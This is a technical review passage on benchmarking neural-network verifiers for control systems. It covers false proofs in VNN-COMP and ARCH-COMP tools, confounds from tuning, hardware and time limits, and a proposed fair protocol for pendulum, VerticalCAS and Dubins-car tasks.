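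Since 2026, a counterexample's input must satisfy the specification exactly. If the output misses by at most 0.0001, the tool gets full points, but its answer can't overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge this is a compromise, because the reference program that evaluates the network also rounds.

Rounding can produce false proofs as well. A 32-bit number has about seven significant digits, so if a verifier adds terms of size 1 and obtains an upper bound of −10⁻⁹, the true bound may be positive. The risk is greatest for bounds just below zero, where LightCROWN's bounds cluster after regular training. A rigorous tool rounds every upper bound up and every lower bound down. According to its developers, PyRAT, a VNN-COMP entrant, accounts for rounding on ordinary processors.

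Some tools return "verified" without a proof. SobolBox samples a network's outputs, searches for the extreme values and reports that a property holds if the values it finds satisfy it. Its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound". On the open-loop ACAS Xu benchmark of 2026, SobolBox scored points for 115 such answers and finished ahead of four other tools. A correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150, so guessing raises the expected score if fewer than one guess in 16 is wrong. Two other entrants, NNV and n2v, include conformal prediction among their methods. Conformal prediction gives probabilistic guarantees, so a table that lists them beside proofs should label them.

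The scores also reflect an error only if someone finds it. In 2026, the tool ACT reported all 200 properties in the image-classifier benchmark ViT as verified, while α,β-CROWN verified 123. ACT received full marks because no tool found a counterexample. Its result may be correct, but the benchmark can't confirm this because its designers had removed most instances with counterexamples. In 2023, the tool Marabou also claimed to have solved every ViT instance, and its claims were later found to be unsound.

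### Tests with hidden counterexamples

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, built a benchmark for catching such errors. They planted 206 counterexamples in 26 small classifiers, so any "verified" verdict on those instances has to be false. The construction works as follows:

1. Choose a random point near the edge of the permitted input region.
2. Train the network to misclassify that point by a small margin and to classify the rest of the region correctly, including the points that recent attacks found.
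3. Attack the finished network with much stronger searches, and keep the instance only if they all miss the planted point.

The benchmark also contains ordinary instances, so that developers can't assume every property is false.

Three well-known verifiers gave false verdicts. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT wrongly reported "verified" on two networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces each small block of values by its mean. Both tools used the library auto_LiRPA, which treated neighbouring blocks as if they never overlapped or left gaps. Because the tools shared this faulty code, agreement between them would have been weak evidence that a verdict was correct. The library's developers have since fixed the bug. The 2023 version of Marabou gave false verdicts on 29 of 30 instances in one tanh network and two ViT networks. Its developers suspect the connection to an external optimiser, but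 the exact cause is unknown. PyRAT gave no false verdicts.

The competition has since adopted the idea. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, every SoundnessBench instance had a counterexample, so a tool could avoid false proofs by never answering "verified". The 2026 version mixes true and false properties. Five tools each verified 14 of the 60 instances, and α,β-CROWN, whose developers proposed the benchmark, also found 45 counterexamples. It received one penalty and NeuralSAT received eight. Tools are penalized for invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs. A bug that produced invalid counterexamples contributed to the 955 incorrect results from Agate, a new tool.

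Another benchmark, SAT ReLU, turns logical formulas with known answers into networks. Half of these networks have a counterexample. On this benchmark, CORA gave one incorrect result and SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, gave 14.

SoundnessBench tests classifiers, so it does not test the gradient bounds, plant models or boundary searches behind a barrier certificate. A test of the boundary search with a known violation would be easy to build. It could use the disc of radius 1.05 and a plant that pushes the state outwards only near the top of the circle. The violation would then lie in a cell that the corner test discards.

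## What must be held fixed when methods are compared

Even a sound verifier can look better or worse than it is if it and its competitors solved problems of different difficulty, ran on hardware of different speeds or had different amounts of time for tuning. The 2026 ARCH-COMP results show how much this matters, because three of the tools attempted mostly the same problems on one server.

### The order of the tools depends on the problem

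The table gives the times Sasaki and colleagues report for six instances. An entry with only a time means the tool verified the instance.

| Instance | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor | 33 s | 3,466 s | unknown |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | unknown | 67 s | 825 s |
| TORA, ReLU controller | 9.0 s | 2.9 s | 66 s |
| TORA, sigmoid controller | 4.7 s | 7.1 s | 0.15 s |
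| Navigation, ordinary training | 412 s | 135 s | not verified |
| Navigation, robust training | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |

CORA was about 100 times faster than CROWN-Reach on the quadrotor, but it could not decide the double pendulum, which CROWN-Reach verified in about a minute. JuliaReach was the slowest of the three on TORA with the ReLU controller and the fastest with the sigmoid controller. Both controllers act on the same plant, but the first must keep the state in a box for 20 seconds, while the second must bring the state into a box within 5 seconds.

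Any of the three tools could therefore look best in a paper that tested only one of these systems. Averaging the times would not help much, because the quadrotor accounts for 94 percent of CROWN-Reach's total time in this table.

### Small changes to the problem

Changing to continuous feedback reversed the verdict on the single pendulum, as described earlier. Other changes are easier to miss. In the unicycle instance, JuliaReach's developers modelled the disturbance as a constant of unknown size, so their proof does not cover a disturbance that varies during the run. The disturbance is bounded by only 0.0001, so letting it vary would probably not change the verdict, but the difference could matter for a larger disturbance.

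Developers sometimes shrink the initial set until the proof succeeds. This is a sensible way to explore a tool's limits, but it makes the verification problem easier. In the quadrotor instance, three positions and three velocities each start within ±0.4. JuliaReach verified the controller in 10 seconds for starts within ±0.004. Each range is a hundredth of the original, so the six-dimensional box has a trillionth of the volume. Covering the full set would take a trillion boxes of that size, or more than 300,000 years at 10 seconds each. CORA took 33 seconds but verified the full set, which is a much stronger result.

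JuliaReach's developers shrank the initial set less for spacecraft docking, halving the two velocity ranges and keeping a quarter of the volume, but they removed the hardest starting states. The specification limits the spacecraft's speed to 0.2 + 0.002054 d, where d is its distance from the other spacecraft. In the original set, a spacecraft can start at a distance of 99 with a speed of 0.396, just below the limit of 0.403. In the reduced set, no starting speed exceeds 0.198, about half that limit. Four boxes of the reduced size would cover the original set, but proving the slow starts safe gives little indication of how hard the faster ones would be to verify.

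The competition's tables label these partial proofs inconsistently. CORA's proof for the reduced cart-pole problem appears as "verified" with an asterisk, while JuliaReach's reduced quadrotor and docking problems appear as "unknown". A count of verified instances would therefore include CORA's partial proof but not JuliaReach's. Missing rows are also ambiguous. JuliaReach failed to verify the navigation controller produced by ordinary training, but this failure is mentioned only in the text and has no row in its results table.

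### Tuning, hardware and time limits

Developers in ARCH-COMP choose settings separately for each problem. JuliaReach's error tolerance ranges from 10⁻⁹ for the pendulums to 0.5 for spacecraft docking. For the robust navigation controller, CROWN-Reach's developers split the initial set into 25 pieces and immrax's developers into 225, while CORA did not need its recursive splitting. CORA's developers tuned its parameters for every benchmark to balance precision against computing time.

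Manzanas Lopez and colleagues note that the 2025 competition reused the 12 benchmarks of 2024, and the 2026 competition reused them again. The results therefore show what each tool can do once its developers know the problem well, but not how it would perform on a new controller with default settings, which matters more to an engineer who wants to use it.

Parallel computation can change the ranking even on identical hardware. JuliaReach analysed the 240 pieces of the TORA problem one after another in 66 seconds, or 0.27 seconds per piece. Its developers point out that the pieces are independent. If the pieces had been divided perfectly among the server's 64 cores, the analysis would have taken about 1.1 seconds, compared with 2.9 seconds for CROWN-Reach. The gain would be smaller in practice, but much of JuliaReach's apparent disadvantage on this instance comes from running the pieces one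 at a time.

Software changes can also matter as much as a new method. An update to the Julia compiler had considerably slowed JuliaReach's older code. After its developers rewrote the Taylor-model libraries, partly for this reason, the time for TORA fell from 232 to 66 seconds and the time for the unicycle from 16 to 7. Sasaki and colleagues advise readers to consider the efficiency of each tool's programming language, but they give no correction factor. Some reported times probably exclude compilation and start-up. JuliaReach falsified two VerticalCAS instances in 0.0003 seconds each, which is far too short to include starting the program.

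Graphics processors (GPUs) also complicate the comparison. CROWN-Reach and immrax can both use one, but the published specification of the ARCH-COMP server lists only a CPU, which may put them at a disadvantage there. Other comparisons may favor the method that uses a GPU. Wei and colleagues ran their pendulum check on a GPU, while dReal runs on CPUs, so the ratio of their times is a poor measure of the two algorithms.

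Time limits affect verdicts directly. VNN-COMP allows 116 seconds for each ACAS Xu property. The same limit in ARCH-COMP would have turned five "verified" results into "unknown":

- CORA on the ordinary navigation controller and the reduced cart-pole
- CROWN-Reach on the ordinary navigation controller and the quadrotor
- JuliaReach on the double pendulum

CORA would then have been the only tool to verify the quadrotor, and nobody would have verified the ordinary navigation controller.

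### Networks trained to be verified

The two navigation controllers differ only in how they were trained. CORA ran 181 times faster on the robustly trained controller than on the ordinary one, and CROWN-Reach ran 6 times faster. As a result, CROWN-Reach was three times faster than CORA on the ordinary controller but ten times slower on the robust one. JuliaReach could verify only the robust one.

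The robust training method comes from CORA's developers. It updates the network using sets of states rather than single points, and CORA's training tools represent these sets as zonotopes. This may favour CORA, because the method trains networks to keep their outputs within tight bounds when a tool propagates sets through them.

A method that trains its own network has an even greater advantage, because it can discard a network it cannot verify and train another, while a verifier given a fixed network must work with that one. If the first method succeeds in 95 percent of cases and the second in 60 percent, the second may still be the better verifier. Finding out would require running both on the same weights.

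### What ARCH-COMP controls

ARCH-COMP has run all tools on the same hardware since 2023. Developers submit each tool in a Docker container, which packages it with the software it needs. A server with a 64-core AMD processor and 995 gigabytes of memory runs the tools automatically. The results and the code are public, so others can repeat the runs.

The organisers do not rank the tools. They say they aim to show the range of existing solutions, and they acknowledge that the choice of benchmarks may favour some tools. The competition therefore has no scores or penalties, and the 2026 report gives no common time limit. This makes it easier for tools with different abilities to take part. For example, immrax could enter despite supporting only continuous feedback, and the CORA and JuliaReach teams could write special code for VerticalCAS, which uses several networks and discrete time. But readers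 have to check the text for each result to find out which problem the tool solved.

The attitude-control instance illustrates the risk. In the 2026 results table, immrax falsified it in 0.92 seconds. The text about the same run describes the benchmark as verified. The other three tools all verified it. There are at least three possible explanations:

- The table or the text contains a mistake.
- The controller is safe under sample-and-hold but not under continuous feedback. The discussion in the 2026 report points this way, and so does the abstract of the 2025 report, which names attitude control as one of two benchmarks with conflicting results.
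- The developers may have understood the task differently. The benchmark's description first requires the system to avoid an unsafe set for 3 seconds and then adds that the aim is to show that this specification does not hold. On that reading, a tool that refutes the specification has "verified the benchmark".

A machine-readable specification would remove the third possibility, because every tool would read the property from the same file. If a "falsified" verdict also had to include the starting state and the run, an independent program could check it under both kinds of feedback. The competition currently distributes its requirements as plain text and its plant models in simple forms such as MATLAB functions. Sasaki and colleagues propose a standard format for the initial set and the property, and possibly a single file that also defines the control period and the connection between plant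 and controller.

### What VNN-COMP controls

VNN-COMP already has such formats for single networks, with ONNX files for the networks and a language called VNN-LIB for the properties. A common format can still leave ambiguities. Ladner and colleagues report that the first version of VNN-LIB had no well-defined syntax or standard parser, so each team wrote its own parser and the tools accepted slightly different files. Version 2.0, released in 2026, has a formal grammar and parsers for several programming languages. It can also express nonlinear conditions and properties that involve more than one network.

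The organisers run the tools on Amazon's cloud, and each team chooses among machines of equal cost. In 2026, ten of the 13 tools used a machine with 32 virtual processor cores and a graphics card, and three used one with 64 virtual cores and no graphics card. Equal cost is a reasonable basis for comparison, but the hardware still differs. The choice of machine can also affect what a proof covers, since PyRAT accounts for rounding only on ordinary processors. Its developers chose the machine without a graphics card in 2025 and the one with a graphics card in 2026.

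Whoever proposes a benchmark sets its time limits, which should total no more than six hours. Since 2025, tools have earned no extra points for finishing faster within the limit. A tool's score on each benchmark is its points as a percentage of the most points any tool earned there. Its final score is the sum of its scores on all benchmarks.

This gives every benchmark the same weight regardless of its size. The control benchmark cersyve has 12 instances and the text-classification benchmark safeNLP has 1,080, so one cersyve instance counts as much as 90 from safeNLP. A tool's score also depends on which other tools take part. On the image-classifier benchmark ViT, ACT's 200 unchallenged proofs reduced α,β-CROWN's score from 100 to 61.5.

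Penalties for incorrect results can also change the ranking. NeuralSAT solved 963 safeNLP instances correctly but had 86 incorrect results, so it scored zero on that benchmark. Without those penalties, it would have gained 89 points and finished third instead of fourth, just ahead of PyRAT. In 2025, the organisers considered a second scoring scheme, which *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* reports would have swapped the ranks of NNV and nnenum.

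Tuning is the least controlled part. In 2025, participants had to choose their parameters before the final test sets became public. In 2026, the tools' developers again supplied the parameters. Wooding's (2026) *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* set planned deadlines of 8 May for new benchmarks and 30 June for the final tool scripts, more than seven weeks apart. A secret test set would not help with ACAS Xu, because its 186 instances have been public for years. NeuralSAT's developers say their tool needs no tuning, while NNV's developers choose a different strategy for each benchmark. Ladner and colleagues include less tuning among their ideas for future competitions.

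Several of the 2026 benchmarks concern control, and the tools' results on them differ widely.

| Benchmark | Instances | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT | NNV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, open loop | 186 | 186 | 186 | 186 | 177 |
| cersyve, safety certificates | 12 | 12 | 12 | 11 | 5 |
| LSNC-ReLU, Lyapunov functions | 80 | 80 | 80 | 8 | 9 |
| Nonlinear adaptive cruise control | 50 | 50 | 49 | 49 | 19 |

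PyRAT solved nearly everything in three of these benchmarks but only a tenth of LSNC-ReLU, where it found 8 counterexamples and proved nothing. LSNC-ReLU tests whether a Lyapunov function decreases along the motion of a planar quadrotor. ACAS Xu no longer separates the leading tools, so a good result there is weak evidence of how well a tool will handle a certificate.

None of these benchmarks requires a tool to track the closed-loop system over time. The benchmark's builder must first turn the control problem into a question about one or more networks, and any error in that step affects all the tools equally.

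### Nine tasks for safety certificates

The cersyve benchmark comes from Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*. They argue that existing network benchmarks do not suit control for two reasons. First, a safety certificate must be correct at every state, but image benchmarks check small regions around individual images, and ACAS Xu checks only part of the state space. Second, a certificate's conditions involve the plant and the controller, not just one network.

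Cersyve-9, the collection by Yang and colleagues, has nine tasks with two to six state variables. Each certificate is a network V that must meet two conditions. Wherever V is at most zero, the state must satisfy the safety constraint, and V must still be at most zero after the next time step. As in counterexample-guided synthesis, Yang and colleagues retrain V on states that violate the conditions, but they first search for such states in batches and then use a solver to attempt a proof.

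The solver uses mixed-integer linear programming, which combines linear constraints with variables that can only be 0 or 1. Each ReLU unit gets one such variable, which records whether the unit is on or off. The method succeeded on all nine tasks, and the table shows four of them. The last column gives the share of feasible states that the certificate covers. Yang and colleagues estimated this share by simulating 100 steps from random starting states.

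| Task | State variables | Fine-tuning | Final proof | Feasible states covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 31 s | 3.9 s | 96% |
| Unicycle with a round obstacle | 3 | 175 s | 11.6 s | 91% |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 83 s | 171.5 s | 40% |
| Robot arm | 6 | 854 s | 5.5 s | 40% |

The robot arm has the most state variables and took the longest to train, but it was quick to verify. Its equations are linear, so the solver can use them directly. For the cart-pole, the solver must also handle a network that models the plant. The times exclude pre-training, which runs for 100,000 iterations, compared with 1,100 iterations for fine-tuning the pendulum's certificate.

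The argument against network-only benchmarks is convincing, but Cersyve-9 solves only part of the problem. Yang and colleagues replace nonlinear plants and constraints with ReLU networks fitted to samples so that a network verifier can handle them. The proof therefore applies to the fitted plant. They accept this and suggest treating the fitted plant as the system under study, which is reasonable for comparing verifiers but proves nothing about the original pendulum. Eight of the nine controllers are simple linear rules with input limits, and only the robot dog's is learned, so the collection mainly tests learned certificates.

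Cersyve-9 comes close to covering all three systems in one collection, with a pendulum and a vehicle that must avoid an obstacle. However, the vehicle is a unicycle that can change speed, unlike a Dubins car, and the collection has no aircraft encounter. Both the pendulum and vehicle tasks also show that a familiar name can easily refer to a different problem.

The pendulum's printed equation multiplies the torque by 9/(ml²), three times the factor of 3/(ml²) for a uniform rod, which the pendulum of Wang and colleagues uses. Cersyve-9 also updates the rod's angle with the new velocity, whereas ARCH-COMP's Euler rule uses the old one. Over ten steps of 0.05 seconds, a constant acceleration a therefore changes the angle by 0.1375a under Cersyve-9's update and 0.1125a under ARCH-COMP's. In the Single Pendulum benchmark, Cersyve-9's update would make the deadline easier to meet.

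The unicycle task records the obstacle's position as seen from the vehicle, so it needs only three state variables. A fixed map would need four: two for position, one for heading and one for speed. Describing the obstacle this way would also reduce the Dubins car with a round obstacle from three variables to two, which would shrink a grid with 100 values per variable from a million points to 10,000. A comparison of two methods must therefore use the same coordinates for both or count the change of coordinates as part of one method.

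VNN-COMP 2026 used 12 networks from this source. The six true and six false instances probably come from six tasks, each with one certificate from before fine-tuning and one from after. The certificates are now fixed files that every tool must accept, which usefully separates training from verification. Three tools solved all 12 instances, with an average time limit of about 90 seconds.

### A protocol for the three systems

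The following protocol combines existing benchmarks with one new definition. The pendulum and VerticalCAS problems come from ARCH-COMP. For the Dubins car, let a be the distance of the obstacle's centre ahead of the car and b its distance to the left. At speed 1 and turning rate u, with u positive for a left turn, the equations are

ȧ = −1 + ub, ḃ = −ua.

| | Pendulum | VerticalCAS | Dubins car |
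|---|---|---|---|
| **Fix:** plant | θ̈ = 2 sin θ + 8T | published equations, with τ falling by 1 each second | speed 1, turning rate within ±0.5 |
| Controller timing | new torque every 0.05 s | new advisory every second | new turning rate every 0.1 s |
| Initial set | θ from 1.0 to 1.175, θ̇ from 0 to 0.2 | h from −133 to −129 ft, descent at 19.5 ft/s, τ = 25, advisory COC | a from 2.5 to 3, b from −0.2 to 0.2 |
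| Requirement | θ from 0 to 1 between 0.5 and 1 s | h outside ±100 ft after each of ten steps, for every permitted acceleration | at least 1 from the obstacle's centre for 5 s |
| **Vary:** difficulty | highest starting angle, up to 1.2 | descent rate, up to 25.2 ft/s | turning limit, down to 0.39 |
| Known false case | supplied network from θ = 1.2, θ̇ = 0.2 | supplied networks at 22.5 ft/s | a controller that always drives straight |
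| **Report:** extra figure | largest torque used | whether the proof covers all accelerations | smallest distance from the obstacle |

The Dubins problem is feasible but not trivial. A car that always turns fully left stays at least 1.08 from the obstacle's centre, while a car that drives straight hits the obstacle within about two seconds. If the turning limit is below about 0.38, no controller can avoid the obstacle from every starting state. In VerticalCAS, the corresponding limit is a descent rate of about 25.2 ft/s. Problems beyond these limits would test only whether a tool can find counterexamples. The known false cases test soundness, because a tool that verifies one has made an error.

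The comparison needs two divisions. In the first, every tool receives the same networks. The organisers train at least ten networks per system from different random seeds, give half to the developers for tuning and release the rest only after the tools are final. Each tool runs once with a single default configuration and once with tuned settings, and its developers report how many hours they spent tuning.

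If a tool cannot prove the full problem, it is run on smaller initial sets from a list fixed in advance, with each side at 50, 25 or 12.5 percent of its original length. All the smaller sets keep the hardest known corner, such as θ = 1.175 and θ̇ = 0.2 for the pendulum, because shrinking a set towards its centre can remove the states that make the problem difficult, as the docking example shows. The results list these proofs separately, with the share of the original volume they cover.

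The time limit is one hour, and the organisers publish the finishing time of every run so that readers can apply any shorter limit. Runs that reach the limit count as unknown and remain in any average, with the limit as a lower bound on their time. All tools run on the same machine, first without its graphics card, and those that can use the card then run again with it. Start-up and compilation times appear in a separate column. Tools that support only continuous feedback solve a separately named version of the problem, which the other tools also attempt if they can.

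In the second division, the plant and the sets stay the same, but each team trains its own controller or certificate. Teams report the results for every random seed, including failures, the total time from the start of pre-training, and the size of the certified set. That size can be compared with the largest possible safe set, which the turning-circle formula gives exactly for the Dubins car and a fine grid approximates for the pendulum. Each team then submits its finished networks to the first division. If other tools also verify them quickly, the speed is due mostly to the training method.

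## How network size is varied, and what it shows

A claim that a method scales to larger networks may refer to the controller network, which chooses the input, or the certificate network, which represents the barrier function. Reachable-set tools bound only the controller. Checking a control barrier function involves only the certificate, while checking a barrier certificate for a learned controller involves both networks. When both are involved, an extra neuron in the certificate usually adds more computation than one in the controller, because a continuous-time proof needs bounds on the certificate's gradient as well as its value.

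### Width and depth

A network's width is the number of neurons in each hidden layer, and its depth is the number of hidden layers. Two networks with about the same number of neurons can have very different numbers of weights. In the competition that Sasaki and colleagues describe, the unicycle's controller has one hidden layer of 500 neurons and the docking controller has two of 256. Including biases, the unicycle's controller has about 3,500 weights and the docking controller has about 67,600, because every neuron in the docking controller's first hidden layer connects to every neuron in its second.

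Depth also loosens bounds, because errors accumulate from layer to layer, and it can slow exact methods. In the tree-trunk task of Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues, a certificate with two layers of 64 units took about 60 times as long to check as one with a single layer of 128, although it had only 15 percent more boundary pieces.

### What the neuron count leaves out

The table compares five competition instances by size and by time to a proof.

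| Instance | Hidden layers | State variables | CORA | CROWN-Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle | 1 × 500 | 4 | 8.0 s | 10.5 s |
| Attitude control | 3 × 64 | 6 | 5.2 s | 3.2 s |
| Quadrotor | 3 × 64 | 12 | 33 s | 3,466 s |
| Navigation, ordinary training | 2 × 64 | 4 | 412 s | 135 s |
| Navigation, robust training | 2 × 64 | 4 | 2.3 s | 22 s |

The largest network is among the easiest to verify. The attitude and quadrotor controllers have the same hidden layers, but CROWN-Reach took about 1,000 times as long on the quadrotor. The quadrotor has twice as many state variables, and six of them start anywhere in a range 0.8 wide, compared with 0.01 for each variable in attitude control.

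The width of the starting ranges matters partly because it affects how many neurons are undecided. A ReLU neuron is undecided in a cell if its input can be either positive or negative there. If no neuron is undecided, even a network with 1,000 neurons is a single linear function in that cell and easy to bound.

Large weights make each undecided unit harder to bound. If a unit computes ReLU(a(x − c)) and a cell extends a distance d on either side of c, the best linear upper bound exceeds the unit's true output by ad/2 at x = c. A unit with ten times the weight therefore needs a cell one tenth as wide for the same error.

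The activation function also has an effect, which depends on the type of proof. A tanh unit is never exactly linear, so it adds some error in every cell. But the range of its slope narrows as the cell shrinks, which helps with certificates. The method of Vertovec and colleagues bounds the slope of an undecided ReLU unit between 0 and 1, however small the cell is.

Two of the competition's TORA controllers allow a rough test of how the activation function affects verification time. Both have three hidden layers of 20 neurons and the same requirement, but one uses ReLU units in those layers and the other uses sigmoid units. All four tools took longer with the sigmoid controller, from about 8 percent longer for immrax to twice as long for CORA. The weights also differ, so the activation function may not explain the whole gap.

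Duplicating every hidden neuron and halving the weights leaving each copy doubles the number of hidden neurons without changing the function the network computes. If linear bound propagation treats both copies alike, it gives the same bounds as before, so it needs the same number of cells but more arithmetic in each.

### Larger certificates

Vertovec and colleagues (L4DC, June 2026) ran their own verifier and the solver dReal on the same trained tanh certificates. The table lists the results by system, and the last column shows their verifier's time divided by the number of regions it examined.

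| System | State variables | Certificate layers | dReal | Their verifier | Time per 1,000 regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier 2 | 2 | 64, 64 | 635 s | 1.7 s | 1.2 s |
| Barrier 3 | 2 | 64, 64 | 1,820 s | 5.8 s | 1.6 s |
| Barrier 4 | 3 | 64, 64 | timed out | 25 s | 1.0 s |
| Darboux | 2 | 128, 256, 128 | timed out | 145 s | 15.8 s |
| 2D-Control | 2 | 64, 64, 8 | not applicable | 5.9 s | 1.3 s |
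| Cart-pole | 4 | 64, 64 | not applicable | 2,147 s | 0.7 s |

The new verifier was 383 and 312 times faster than dReal on the two systems that dReal finished. Part of the gap is due to the new verifier running on a graphics card. Both programs received identical networks, so differences in training cannot explain the gap.

The effect of network size is harder to judge from these results, because each system has a certificate of only one size. dReal timed out on Barrier 4, which is the tree-trunk task with its steering formula built in. That certificate has the same hidden layers as the two dReal had verified, so the different outcome was due to the plant. On Darboux, both the plant and the network changed, so their effects can't be separated.

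The time per region, in the last column, better indicates the effect of network size. The Darboux certificate has about 15 times as many weights as a certificate with two layers of 64, and each region took 10 to 22 times as long. The number of regions depends much more on the system than on network size, since the smallest and largest counts both came from certificates with two layers of 64.

The size of a certificate network is also partly a choice. Vertovec and colleagues used 512 neurons for Darboux and report a larger certified set than earlier work. In *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026) found a valid certificate for the same system with eight hidden neurons. Their certificate only had to separate a given initial set from the unsafe set, which is easier than certifying as many states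 as possible.

### Controllers at half, one and two times the usual size

Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) came closest to a controlled experiment on network size in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*. For each of three competition plants, they trained controllers with 0.5, 1 and 2 times the usual number of neurons, varying the width and keeping the depth fixed. All the controllers learned by imitating a model predictive controller, which plans ahead by repeated optimisation.

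FABRIC encloses the states reachable from the initial set during the first part of the run, then works backwards from the goal and the unsafe set for the last few steps. For the unicycle, it computes 47 steps forwards and three backwards. It proves avoidance by showing that none of the forward sets overlaps the unsafe set, and that the last one contains no state that might enter the unsafe set in the remaining steps. It proves that the system reaches its goal by showing that the last forward set lies inside a set of states from which arrival is guaranteed.

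To account for the network at each backward step, FABRIC encodes the plant and the ReLU controller as a mixed-integer linear program and computes the smallest and largest values of each state variable that could lead into the target.

The table gives total times in seconds for the small, medium and large controllers. Forward analysis proves both properties in one run, so the FABRIC column shows the sum of FABRIC's separate times for the two properties.

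| Plant | Hidden layers | Width | Forward analysis | FABRIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 3 | 50, 100, 200 | 2.0, 2.2, 3.3 | 17, 17, 26 |
| Unicycle | 1 | 250, 500, 1,000 | 1,303, 1,158, 2,928 | 573, 521, 793 |
| Attitude control | 3 | 32, 64, 128 | 6,980, 5,823, 7,223 | 12,366, 10,808, 14,841 |

Verification time does not rise steadily with network size. In forward analysis, the medium controller was faster to verify than the small one for both the unicycle and attitude control. The large controllers are four times as wide as the small ones, and took 1.7 times as long to verify for TORA, 2.2 times for the unicycle and 1.03 times for attitude control. The choice of plant affected the time far more. The small attitude controller took about 3,500 times as long as the small TORA controller, although it has fewer neurons (96 versus 150).

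The times for attitude control may be nearly flat because Akinwande and colleagues stop each solver call after 600 seconds. They then use the best bound proved so far, which is valid but may be loose. Computing the final lower and upper bounds for six state variables takes 12 calls. If the calls run one after another and all reach the limit, they take 7,200 seconds, almost exactly the time for the large controller. A still larger network would then add little time, and the extra difficulty would appear only as looser bounds.

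In the backward calculations, a change in the number of rounds can hide the effect of network size. FABRIC can use the box it has just computed as a smaller search region and repeat the calculation until the box barely shrinks. In a separate test of five backward steps for attitude control, this took 1,166 seconds for the small controller and 627 for the large one, and the final boxes had the same volume to three digits. Without repetition, the time rose with network size, from 78 to 146 seconds.

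The published tables give one time per controller and don't report variation across seeds or how well each controller performs its task. The medium controllers' faster times could therefore be due to luck in training. The times also can't be compared with those from ARCH-COMP, because the sets differ. In attitude control, for example, the three orientation variables start in ranges 0.5 wide instead of 0.01. For the unicycle, the printed initial speed of about 1.5 is above the printed domain's upper limit of 1, so anyone who rebuilds the test should check the code.

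### Equal size, different training

The two controllers in the navigation task of Sasaki and colleagues are the same size, with two hidden layers of 64 units each. They differ only in whether they were trained on single states or sets of states.

This made verification 181 times faster for CORA and six times faster for CROWN-Reach, which split the initial set into 25 pieces instead of 640. Both speedups are larger than the effect of quadrupling the width in the FABRIC experiment, although the tools and plants differ.

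Training on sets probably helps by keeping the range of possible outputs narrow, so each step starts from a tighter enclosure. Small gains compound over the task's 30 control steps. If one controller's enclosures grow by an extra 10 percent per step, they end up about 17 times as wide as another's.

This result makes size comparisons hard to trust unless the networks are trained the same way. A large network trained on sets could easily appear simpler to verify than a small one trained in the ordinary way.

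### Small certificates and ten seeds

Kranzlmüller and colleagues bring verification into the training of a certificate. Their loss function covers whole sets of states instead of samples:

1. Enclose the certificate's values on the unsafe set, and penalise a lower bound that is not above zero.
2. Enclose its values on the initial set, and penalise an upper bound above zero.
3. Split the domain into pieces and discard those where the certificate cannot be zero. On the rest, bound Ḃ and penalise an upper bound that is not below zero.

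When the total loss reaches zero, all three barrier conditions hold, so training ends with a proof and no separate solver is needed.

Kranzlmüller and colleagues tested the method on 13 systems with two to nine state variables, none of which includes a controller network. The method succeeded with all ten seeds on every system. FOSSIL, an established tool that alternates between training and checking, succeeded in 70 percent of runs on a linear system with six variables and 80 percent on one with eight. However, FOSSIL was faster on four of the 13 systems, including one where it took 0.1 seconds compared with 19. The team also chose the architecture and training settings separately for each system, which makes a perfect success rate easier to achieve.

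A second experiment compares three certificate architectures on three of these systems: a linear function with no hidden layer, a network with one hidden layer of eight neurons, and a network with two hidden layers of five neurons each. The table gives success rates and average times for one fixed setting of the splitting procedure.

| Plant | State variables | Linear function | One layer of 8 | Two layers of 5 |
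|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 4 | 100%, 0.6 s | 90%, 48 s | 30%, 146 s |
| Polynomial | 3 | 50%, 5.1 s | 100%, 1.2 s | 80%, 19 s |
| With exponential and sine terms | 2 | 0% | 60%, 8.8 s | 90%, 12 s |

No architecture is best on all three plants. On the linear plant, the linear function's flat zero level is enough to separate the sets, and training took only 27 passes on average, compared with about 4,800 for the network with eight neurons. The linear function never worked on the third plant, although that plant has the fewest state variables. A certificate can therefore be too small as well as too large, and a plant's equations can matter more than its number of variables.

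Ten seeds are enough to detect only large differences. If two architectures were equally reliable, a gap at least as wide as the one between 60 and 90 percent would appear about 30 percent of the time. The gap between 100 and 30 percent on the linear plant is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The precision of the enclosure can also change how the networks rank. With more rounds of splitting but fewer splits in each, the success rate of the deepest network on the third plant fell from 90 to 40 percent, while that of the network with eight neurons stayed at 60 percent. An architecture may therefore fail because the verifier's settings do not suit it.

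The average times appear to leave out failed runs, which would make architectures that often fail look faster than they are. At one setting, the linear function succeeded in two of ten runs on the polynomial plant, with an average of 2,603 training passes. Counting the other eight runs at the 10,000-pass limit mentioned in the paper would have raised the average above 8,000.

### Designing a fair sweep

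A size sweep should change one quantity at a time. One series could vary the controller's width at a fixed depth, and another its depth at a fixed width. A separate series is needed to vary the certificate's size with the controller held fixed. The plant, the sets, the horizon and the control interval must stay the same throughout.

Networks of different sizes also need to perform the task equally well. Otherwise, a small network may be easy to verify because it barely reacts to the state, or quick to refute because it is unsafe. In Single Pendulum, the controller passes from a starting angle of 1.175 radians and fails from 1.2, so retraining it at another size could easily change the verdict. A better test would accept only networks that bring the rod below the limit by a similar margin in simulation, for instance 0.05 to 0.06 radians when started from the worst corner.

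Each network size needs at least ten seeds, and the training method and tuning effort should be the same for every size. The results should include every run and mark those that timed out. A median time is safer than an average because it is still exact if fewer than half of the runs time out. For tools that continue after a solver call times out, the results should also include the number of calls that timed out and the size of the final enclosure.

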